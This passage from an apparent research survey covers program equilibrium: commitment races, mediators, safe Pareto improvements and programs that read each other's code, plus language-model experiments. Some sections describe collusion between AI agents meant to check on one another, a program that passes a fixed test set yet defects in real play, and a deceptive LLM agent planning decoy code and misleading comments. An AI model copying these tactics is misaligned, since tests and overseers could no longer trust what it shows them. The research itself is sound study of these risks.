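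If player 2's program insists with probability *q*, player 1 can expect 3(1 − *q*) from insisting and 2*q* from yielding. The punishment is harshest when these are equal, at *q* = 3/5, and player 1 then gets 1.2 on average from either action. Player 1's program punishes player 2 in the same way, so both programs insist three fifths of the time and each player gets 1.2 on average. Player 1 gets 3 with probability 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.24 and 2 with the same probability. The other 52% of the time, nobody gets the item. Either player could have had 2 by submitting the other's program.

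Choosing between these two programs is the same game, except that each player gets 1.2 instead of 0 when they disagree. If player 2 submits the program for (2, 3) with probability *p*, player 1 gets 3(1 − *p*) + 1.2*p* from submitting the program for (3, 2) and 2*p* + 1.2(1 − *p*) from submitting the program for (2, 3). Player 1 should give way only if *p* is more than 9/13, or about 69%. The programs reduce the loss from disagreement, but the players still have to decide who gives way.

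### Reasons to expect agreement

Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine two parties signing the same contract without talking first. They think it fairly likely if the parties can talk, even if this is only cheap talk, which doesn't directly affect payoffs or bind anyone. Real buyers and sellers regularly talk and then sign the same contract.

Cheap talk can work here because an announcement gives both players a reason to act on it. If player 2 believes that player 1 will submit the program for (3, 2), player 2 does best to submit the same text, and player 1 then does best to keep to the announcement. A standard contract can help in a similar way, even if it is nobody's favourite, as long as each party expects the other to use it.

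Some agreements also stand out without any talk, and Thomas Schelling called these focal points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the only payoff profile that is both equal and efficient. In the insist-or-yield game, the players can use the lottery with sealed numbers, which gives each 2.5 on average without requiring either to accept the worse role in advance.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a favourable case in another way. A player who submits CliqueBot gets 1 against a program that always defects, the same as they would get by defecting, so offering to cooperate doesn't lower their payoff there. Since programs like FairBot respond to how the other program behaves rather than how it is written, players who agree that they want to cooperate don't also have to agree on a program's text.

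Once players have chosen an equilibrium, a convention can keep them there. If most players submit the same efficient program, a newcomer does best to copy it. Bad conventions are just as stable, which may be a reason to design the options carefully. Kalai and colleagues suggest building sets of commitment devices whose equilibria are all efficient, or all fair in some sense.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) cites Matthew Rabin's 1991 model of communication before a game. Rabin assumed that the players know each other's strategies exactly, apart from random draws. In bargaining problems, each player then gets at least the payoff from the efficient outcome that is worst for them, which is 2 in the insist-or-yield game. This guarantee no longer holds if the players can be wrong about each other's strategies.

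### Conflict over shares

I find it easy to believe that talk would settle the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Players who want different agreements may talk and still fail to agree. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. In the version that Sauerberg and Oesterheld use, both get −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each driver an expected payoff of 3. But if each expects the other to swerve, each expects 5 from daring, so both turn down the coin toss. Asking the drivers what they expect may not help, since a driver gains by claiming to be sure that the other will swerve.

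Programs that read each other can make this worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two people whose AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the players don't meet and both get 0. Suppose each player thinks the other has probably submitted an accommodating program, which proposes its owner's favourite slot but accepts the other player's favourite if the other program always picks it. Each player's best reply is then a program that always picks their own favourite. If both players reason this way, they never meet, even though each chose the best program given their beliefs.

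Players are similarly tempted to move first. In the insist-or-yield game, a player who visibly commits to insisting before the other has chosen gets 3, because the other gets nothing unless they yield. Both players therefore have a reason to hurry, and if each commits before seeing the other's commitment, both get 0. This is known as a commitment race. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

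According to the agenda, both sides may prefer commitments that don't let them back down, even if their demands turn out to be incompatible, because a side known to back down invites high demands.

If the players fail to coordinate on an equilibrium, how much they lose depends on the threats in their programs. In equilibrium nobody carries out these threats, so the theorem can use the harshest ones available without lowering anyone's payoff. But when the players aim for different equilibria, both programs carry out their threats. This seems to me the most serious objection to reading the theorem as good news. Several proposals try to address it, either by ruling out some of the equilibria or by making failure less harmful.

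### Mediators and groups of deviators

One way to rule out equilibria is to demand more stability. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) study mediators, reliable parties that players can authorise to act for them. A mediator follows a fixed rule that depends on the messages it receives, and it can't force anyone to use it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both authorise it, and defect on a player's behalf if only that player does. A player who stays out then gets a payoff of at most 1, so both authorise the mediator.

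So far this only repeats what CliqueBot does. But Monderer and Tennenholtz require a strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can change their behaviour together so that every member gains. The group may include everyone, so an outcome that all the players could improve on together is not a strong equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this requirement removes mutual defection and leaves only the two efficient edges of the kite. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that mediators can achieve this stability in a broad class of settings. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz find a natural class of mediators that also make the outcomes fair.

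The condition does little to resolve conflict over how the players divide the payoffs. The bargain (13/3, 1) satisfies it because player 1 would not join player 2 in leaving that bargain. In the insist-or-yield game, both (3, 2) and (2, 3) satisfy it.

With three or more players, requiring that no group can gain by switching strategies together can rule out every equilibrium. Suppose each of three players names one of the others. If two name each other, they divide 10 and the third gets 0. Player 1 gets 6 and player 2 gets 4 if they pair up, player 2 gets 6 and player 3 gets 4 if they pair up, and player 3 gets 6 and player 1 gets 4 if they pair up. If players 1 and 2 are paired, player 2 can get 6 instead of 4 by pairing with player 3, who then gets 4 instead of 0. The other two pairs break up in the same way.

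A mediator that picks the pair by lottery can't prevent this. A player averages 6 only if the lottery always picks the same pair, and that pair then breaks up as before. If nobody averages 6, the member of any pair who would get 6 gains by leaving together, so the pair stays only if the member who would get 4 already averages at least 4. Each player is the one who would get 4 in one of the three pairs, so all three must average at least 4. Their averages would then total at least 12, but there is only 10 to divide.

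Someone also has to choose the mediator's rule, and that choice largely determines which agreement the players get. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) train a mediator alongside the agents it serves. They train it to maximize the agents' total welfare, subject to constraints that encourage the agents to use it.

### Freaky Fairness

If payoffs are in money and the programs can make payments, a rule for dividing the total could single out one agreement. Vladimir Slepnev, who proved that two FairBots cooperate, proposed a program of this kind and called it Freaky Fairness. It works as follows:

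1. Calculate the total that each possible group of players could secure against everyone else.
2. Check which of the other programs are exact copies.
3. If all of them are, play the outcome with the highest total payoff, then make payments so that each player ends up with their Shapley value.
4. Otherwise, join the other copies in holding the remaining players to the total that they could secure as a group.

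The Shapley value is the amount a player adds to a group on joining it, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. With two players, each gets what they could secure alone plus half of what remains of the highest total after both secured amounts are subtracted. In the insist-or-yield game, each can secure 1.2 and the highest total is 5, so each gets 1.2 + 1.3 = 2.5. In the trust game from Cooper and colleagues, player 1 can secure 3, player 2 can secure 0 and the highest total is 6, so player 1 gets 4.5 and player 2 gets 1.5.

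Slepnev argued that no player or group of players could gain by submitting something else. In 2011, after a reader found a mistake, he wrote that the result applied much less widely than he had thought. The claim about groups fails in the naming game if the players can pay each other. Any two of them can secure the full 10 by naming each other, while one player alone can secure nothing. The Shapley value gives each player 10/3, so two players who switch to other programs together raise their joint payoff from 20/3 to 10. A player who switches alone gets 0, so the program is still an ordinary equilibrium.

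Even with two players, Freaky Fairness is one of many copy-matching programs. Player 2 in the trust game might prefer a program that divides the total equally, giving each player 3, and could call that fair too. If player 1 submits Freaky Fairness and player 2 submits the equal-division program, player 1's program keeps the money, and the players get 3 and 0.

### Improving on an outcome that nobody can predict

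Safe Pareto improvements reduce the damage a dispute can do without resolving it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces them with an example in which two countries want the same desert, which has oil under it. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so sending the army is better whatever the other side does. If both commissions demand the desert, there is a war.

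The two countries can instead give their commissions new instructions. The commissions must leave the armies at home, and they receive rewards as if a clash of demands were still as bad as a war. For the commissions, the numbers are the same as before, so they should make the same demands as before. For the countries, one outcome has changed:

| What the commissions do | Countries' payoffs by default | Payoffs with the new instructions |
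|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **One demands, one refrains** | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| **Both refrain** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country does worse under the new instructions, whatever the commissions decide, and nobody has to predict the decision. In the symmetric equilibrium, for example, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. By default, the chance of war is then 1/16 and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. With the new instructions, each country's expected payoff is 1.

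The instructions can form a program equilibrium. Each country submits a program that gives the new instructions if the other's program is analogous and otherwise demands the desert with an army. A country that submits anything else gets at most 0, its minimax payoff. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement has an equilibrium like this, as long as each player would get at least their minimax payoff by default.

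The guarantee rests on two assumptions about the delegates. The first is that they never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the other delegates do, and that removing such actions doesn't change their play. The second is that they play two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Focal points are a difficulty for the second assumption, because names can affect what people choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating any context that matters as extra information, separate from the game's actions and payoffs. The assumption would then either not apply to games with such context or require a way to translate the context along with the actions. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't model this, and assume that no context affects the delegates' decisions.

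Oesterheld has since raised a different problem, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls the justification gap. The new instructions are better than the default, but that doesn't show that a country should choose them, because a country that can bind its commission has other options, such as binding it to demand the desert no matter what.

The same idea can protect a player against threats. The player gives its delegate a surrogate goal, something harmless that the delegate cares about slightly more than the real goal. A threatener can then do better by threatening the surrogate. As long as the delegate gives in as often as before, the threatener loses nothing, and carrying out the threat no longer destroys what the player values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, this arguably works only if the player adopts the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments.

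### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this reasoning to choices between games in general, such as a designer's choice between two sets of rules that each have several equilibria. If two games have the same structure and every outcome of one is better than the matching outcome of the other, the designer can choose the better game without predicting how people will play it.

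In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) replace the delegates' new instructions with a token game. Each player picks a symbol, and the players commit in advance to what they will really do for each combination of symbols. In their paper on applicability, they also allow payments, including to outsiders.

An outsider can help the drivers in Chicken. Each driver writes "dare" or "swerve". Whatever they write, both really swerve, for a total of 6, and then make payments until each has what they would have earned from the written choices. If both wrote "dare", each must give up 12 to go from 3 to −9, which leaves 24 for the outsider. Before playing, the drivers sell the outsider the right to that money. In the mixed equilibrium each dares one time in six, so an outsider who expects this equilibrium will pay up to 24/36, or 2/3. At that price, each driver keeps 1/3 whatever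 they write, so their incentives are the same as in the real game. If they play as the outsider expects, their expected joint payoff rises from 16/3 to 6, the most that the game offers.

Such an improvement exists in almost every game whose payoffs don't always add up to the same total, provided the buyer gives every plausible outcome some chance. The players must be able to transfer payoffs, and the buyer must be unable to influence their play. The players must also make no other commitments before the sale, because otherwise they could raise the price by committing to crash more often.

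Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their methods, except the sale to outsiders, on random two-player games, using 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. But a game often has several safe Pareto improvements, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. Payments tended to worsen this disagreement because they let one player take more of the gain at the other's expense.

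### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues give a partial answer to the problem of choosing between improvements. In their model, the players have beliefs about each other's programs that may be wrong. Each player submits a default program and a procedure for renegotiating. If both players' programs can renegotiate, the programs first compute what their defaults would do against each other. If the result is inefficient and both procedures propose the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

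Adding such a procedure can't hurt a player if the others respond to the new program exactly as they would to its default. For example, when the meeting assistants insist on different slots, they could fall back on the third, and both players would get 1 instead of 0.

The procedures still have to propose the same improvement, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes. The programs then choose an efficient outcome from those in both sets. Suppose both default programs in the insist-or-yield game insist, which would give each player 0. Player 1's program accepts any outcome that gives player 2 at most 2, and player 2's program accepts any that gives player 1 at most 2. The best outcome in both sets is (2, 2). The programs can produce it with a lottery that picks (3, 2) and (2, 3) with probability 40% each and otherwise gives both players 0.

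Offering (2, 2) does not reduce player 1's chance of getting 3. If player 2's program had also accepted (3, 2), that outcome would have been in both sets, and the programs would have chosen it over (2, 2). The offer also does not reward player 2 for refusing (3, 2), which would have given player 2 the same payoff of 2. In other cases, an unconditional offer could lead the programs to settle on the fallback when a better outcome was available, so each program's set depends on the other program's procedure.

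DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, players always weakly prefer programs that guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff that player could get in any efficient outcome. This is the same floor as in Rabin's model, but the players no longer need to know each other's strategies. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the floor can't in general be raised. The lottery that gives each player 2 produces an inefficient outcome one time in five, and the players may have no individual reason to agree on 2.5 instead.

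How much the floor helps a player depends on the game. In Chicken, it raises a driver's minimum payoff from −9 to 1, the payoff from swerving when the other driver dares. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating while the other player defects is an efficient outcome, so the floor is 0, which is less than a player can guarantee by defecting.

The result also requires each player to be certain that the others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate or for adding the fallback to their set. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé worked on the paper, lists two objections to this assumption. Players might base their demands on crude information, such as whether the other side renegotiates at all, and bargain harder with those who do. The published procedure also offers the fallback to any program of the right type, so an opponent has little to lose by making higher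 demands. Offering it only to programs that don't raise their demands appears to solve this, but nobody has yet confirmed it formally.

A player who expects disagreement to do little harm may demand more from the start. The other side would then do better to refuse any safe Pareto improvement. The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two conditions that might prevent this. Under the weaker one, a player's demands must be the same whether or not the other side takes part. Under the stronger one, they must match what the player would have demanded knowing in advance that the other side would refuse. A player who demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50% with that knowledge, meets the first condition and fails the second. It is not yet known which condition an opponent would insist on.

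## How much must be visible, and which equilibria appear in experiments

The folk theorem assumes that programs can read all of each other's code, but few companies would publish the software that negotiates for them. More often, players know only that two systems come from the same developer, or how a system behaved in tests.

### One number instead of the code

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) shows that very little information can be enough for cooperation. Each player submits a policy that maps a single number, measuring how much the two policies differ, to a strategy for the base game. A mediator might supply this number, or the players might infer it from knowing that both policies come from the same code base.

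In one example Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold for their policy. The policy receives a number equal to the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn independently for each player. It cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold.

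If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and both policies always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers their threshold to 1 − *x*, where *x* is at most 1/2. The gap is now *x*, so player 2's policy cooperates with probability 1 − *x*. Player 1's policy cooperates with probability 1 − 2*x*, because its threshold has fallen by *x* and the gap has grown by *x*. In this game, a player gets 3 if the other cooperates and an extra 1 for defecting, so player 1's expected payoff is

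3(1 − *x*) + 2*x* = 3 − *x*.

Player 1 therefore loses by deviating. Lowering the threshold below 1/2 only makes player 2 defect more, since player 1's policy already always defects. Raising it above 1 also widens the gap, without benefiting player 1.

Cooperation is harder to sustain with the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 from earlier sections. The same deviation then earns 3 + *x* − 2*x*². At *x* = 1/4 this is 3.125, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so thresholds of 1 are no longer an equilibrium. Equal thresholds are an equilibrium only up to 2/3. At 2/3, each policy cooperates two thirds of the time, and each player gets about 2.56.

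Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also prove a folk theorem for two players. For every individually rational strategy profile, some measure of difference makes that profile an equilibrium outcome. The measure needs only two values, 0 if the other player has submitted the agreed policy and 1 otherwise. The policies follow the agreement when the value is 0 and punish when it is 1. Copy-matching programs work the same way, except that they make the comparison themselves.

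Whoever designs the measure therefore strongly influences which agreements are possible. Some lopsided agreements require a strange measure that counts two copies of the same policy as different. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues exclude such measures and study symmetric games where each player's payoff is the sum of two amounts, one for each player's action. They assume that the measure treats the players alike, is lowest for copies, and lets a player look as different as possible while playing any strategy. They show that any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on then gives both players the same payoff, because a player who got less could do better by copying the other's policy. This removes much of the conflict over shares, though mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

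### Learning to cooperate

Players who learn by trial and error may never find a cooperative equilibrium. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the networks have to learn how to cooperate. The networks took turns improving their responses to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection. A policy that cooperates only with similar policies is the best response to itself, but defecting is the better response to most other policies, so neither network gains by starting to cooperate.

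In another 28 runs, each network first learned to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. After this preparation, 26 of the 28 pairs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff across all 28 runs was about −2.77, where mutual defection gives −5 and mutual cooperation gives −1. The networks cooperated almost fully at the end of the preparation, then became less cooperative while training against each other.

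In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) calculate when gradual learning leads towards cooperation. In their model, each player chooses a number. A player's probability of cooperating depends on their own number plus the other player's number multiplied by a coupling γ, so raising one's own number makes both players more cooperative.

Suppose both players start out cooperating half the time, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Cooperating earns a player 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3, so a player's own cooperation lowers their payoff by 1.5. The other player's cooperation raises it by 3.5, from an average of 0.5 to 4. A small increase in a player's number therefore raises that player's payoff if 3.5γ is more than 1.5, or γ is more than 3/7.

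The rules of this model fix γ, so a player can't benefit from the other player's response while refusing to respond in turn. Todorov and colleagues also let neural networks learn the coupling. Networks that started with coupling above the threshold reached high payoffs, but those that started with no coupling did not reliably learn to cooperate.

### Beliefs about the other program

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general model of partly visible code. It studies cooperation as possible collusion between AI agents meant to check on one another.

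Both players choose from the same finite set of programs. Each program receives a belief instead of the other program's text. The belief assigns a probability to every program the other player might have submitted, and a transparency map determines which belief each submission produces. With full transparency, the belief assigns probability 1 to the program the other player submitted. With no transparency, every submission produces the same belief.

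Programs written for full transparency need a rule for what to do when they are uncertain which opponent they face. Duclaux and colleagues have each program work out which possible opponents it would cooperate with under full transparency. It then cooperates if, according to its belief, the probability of facing one of them is at least α, the caution parameter. That belief may be misleading, so even a program that never cooperates with a defector under full transparency can now do so.

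### Deviations that the other program cannot see

A program can punish a deviation only if the deviation changes the belief it receives. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program the player might submit, every belief that program might receive and every action in the base game, there is a replacement program that

- produces the same belief in the other player's program as the original does, and
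- plays that action when it receives that belief.

They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. A pure program equilibrium is one in which neither player chooses their program at random.

To see why, suppose that in such an equilibrium player 1's program plays *a* and player 2's plays *b*, but player 1 would get more by playing *x* against *b*. Player 1 can then switch to a program that plays *x* but looks the same to player 2's program. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays *b*, and player 1 gains. This contradicts the assumption that the original programs were in equilibrium, so *a* must be a best response to *b*. By the same argument, *b* must be a best response to *a*, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

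Players can produce any pure Nash equilibrium of the base game by submitting programs that always play its actions. A player who switches to another program still faces the same opposing action, and so gains nothing. These equilibria exist at every level of transparency.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect in every pure equilibrium even if only one of them has undetectable deviations. By the first half of the argument, that player must defect. The other player would then get 0 by cooperating, but could get at least 1 by submitting a program that always defects.

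Testing a program on a fixed set of inputs can fail to reveal deviations. Suppose player 2's program learns only how player 1's program behaved on a list of 1,000 test inputs. Player 1 can write a program that gives the expected answer on all 1,000 and defects on everything else. If the input in the real game isn't on the list, player 2's program can't detect this. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter a deviation only if the program being tested can't distinguish them from the real interaction. The simulations of Cooper and colleagues meet this condition.

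The theorem covers only the extreme case in which players can hide every deviation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this would require that, for any given belief, every group of programs that look alike contains at least one that cooperates and one that defects. Under full transparency, each program is alone in its group, so the condition fails. Between these extremes, more transparency may not always allow more equilibria, because it also changes the beliefs to which programs respond. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether it does in general, but test the question experimentally in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

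### Eight programs that can read everything

The experiments use eight programs. Two each play a fixed action. Four simulate their opponent against simple programs and respond to the result. For instance, TitForTatBot checks what the opponent would do against an unconditional cooperator and does the same. The other two search for proofs of limited length. DupocBot is FairBot with this limit, while CupodBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect.

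Duclaux and colleagues used Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, to work out what these programs do against each other. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code. One of the proofs settles, for their proof system, what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which Critch, Dennis and Russell had left as an open question.

Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's text turns it into CupodBot. The same swap turns any proof in the system into another proof of the same length, so either both programs find the proof they are looking for or neither does. If both did, DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, yet CupodBot would defect, which is impossible if the system proves only true statements. So both searches fail, DupocBot defects, and CupodBot cooperates.

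The experiments use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Under full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. The players always cooperate in one group and always defect in another. The third is a single equilibrium in which they choose their programs at random, both cooperate 11 times in 18, and get 1.5 each on average.

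Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory, to see which of these equilibria a population would reach. In this model, programs meet at random, and a program becomes more common if it earns more than the population average. All 1,000 populations that started from random mixtures of programs ended in full cooperation.

In this model, DupocBot can spread in a population of defectors even when it is rare. It gets 0 against defectors, just as they do against each other, but 2 against another DupocBot. Unconditional cooperators can then survive alongside it, but if they exceed two thirds of the population, defectors would do better than average and start to spread. At exactly two thirds, with DupocBot making up the rest, a defector would average ⅔ · 3 = 2, the same as everyone else.

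The result depends somewhat on the choice of programs. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs designed to defect against one particular opponent, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. One of these cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, so it rewards unconditional defectors and punishes DupocBot, the program that would replace them.

Two of the original pairings also depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be. The main results assume that DupocBot can't find the proofs it needs in those cases. If it can, 95.9% of the populations reach full cooperation.

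### Hiding part of the information

Duclaux and colleagues then reduced transparency in steps of 0.01. They define transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, that uncertainty is three bits, so a signal at level 0.5 leaves an average of 1.5 bits.

The belief gives more weight to programs that resemble the one the other player submitted. In one set of experiments, programs count as similar if they act alike against the eight opponents. In the other, they count as similar if it takes few changes to turn one program's code into the other's. The table gives the lowest level of transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

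| Caution (α) | Signal based on behaviour | Signal based on code |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. With a caution of 0.8 and a signal based on behaviour, for example, every population cooperated fully at level 0.48, while at 0.47 every equilibrium was mutual defection. Populations below the threshold nearly always ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were three narrow ranges in the behaviour-based experiments, where populations cycled between programs and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

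We can infer little from these thresholds about how much transparency real agents would need. All eight programs have the same level of caution, and players cannot add a program that resembles DupocBot but defects, though a larger set could include many such imitations. The sharp threshold also depends on the unsolved problem about proof lengths. If DupocBot can find the proofs in question, full cooperation is still an equilibrium at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it is also an equilibrium at some low levels of transparency and not at those in between.

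### Programs written by language models

Reading an unfamiliar program used to be a serious practical obstacle. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly.

Language models are much better at this task. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked them to predict whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' class names and comments were missing, and 84% of the time when random strings replaced all the names in the code. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict.

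Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs for two games. One was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and collect coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

Each pair of agents played ten matches. Before each match, the agents could rewrite their programs after seeing their opponent's previous one, and during the match the programs could read each other's current code. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to deceive their opponent where this helped.

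The cooperative agents mostly wrote defensive programs and sometimes copied parts of their opponent's program. Agents of every type generally scored best against cooperative agents, but exploited them only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents.

In one match of the Coin Game, a deceptive agent planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. The agent also planned to disguise this as a simple rule, using a decoy function and misleading comments. The finished program made the prediction but contained neither the decoy nor the misleading comments. It never read its opponent's current code and relied on what the agent had learned from the previous match.

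The programs used their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat, which uses only the opponent's past moves. The base game lasts ten rounds, so much of the cooperation may come from repetition rather than the transparency that the one-shot theorem relies on.

A separate test with the model DeepSeek-V3 has the same difficulty. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked it to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without letting the two sides coordinate while writing them. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves over 20 rounds, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. But the instructions also suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so the high rate doesn't show that the programs recognised each other's code.

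Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also applied replicator dynamics to their three types of agent. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. The theorem's standard is much stricter because it requires that no program of any kind do better against the other player's program. Comparing three types of agent can't establish that.

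Glass replaces code with ordinary language. Players describe their strategies in words, and a language model decides what each strategy would do after reading the other. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum equally or keeps it all, and every strategy plays both dictator and recipient against all the others. The most successful of the nine strategies shared with exactly those that would share in return. The strategy that always kept everything came last, because only the one that always shared would share with it.

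When the matching strategy played a copy of itself, its rule allowed either sharing or taking, and the language model chose sharing. The payoffs also favoured cooperation, since receiving one share made up for giving about five.

Some conditionally cooperative strategies clashed with each other. One, meant to stop people from supporting exploiters, refused to share with anyone who shared with those who always take. Another, meant to protect the generous, treated each opponent as that opponent would treat someone who always shares. When these two met, each took everything from the other.
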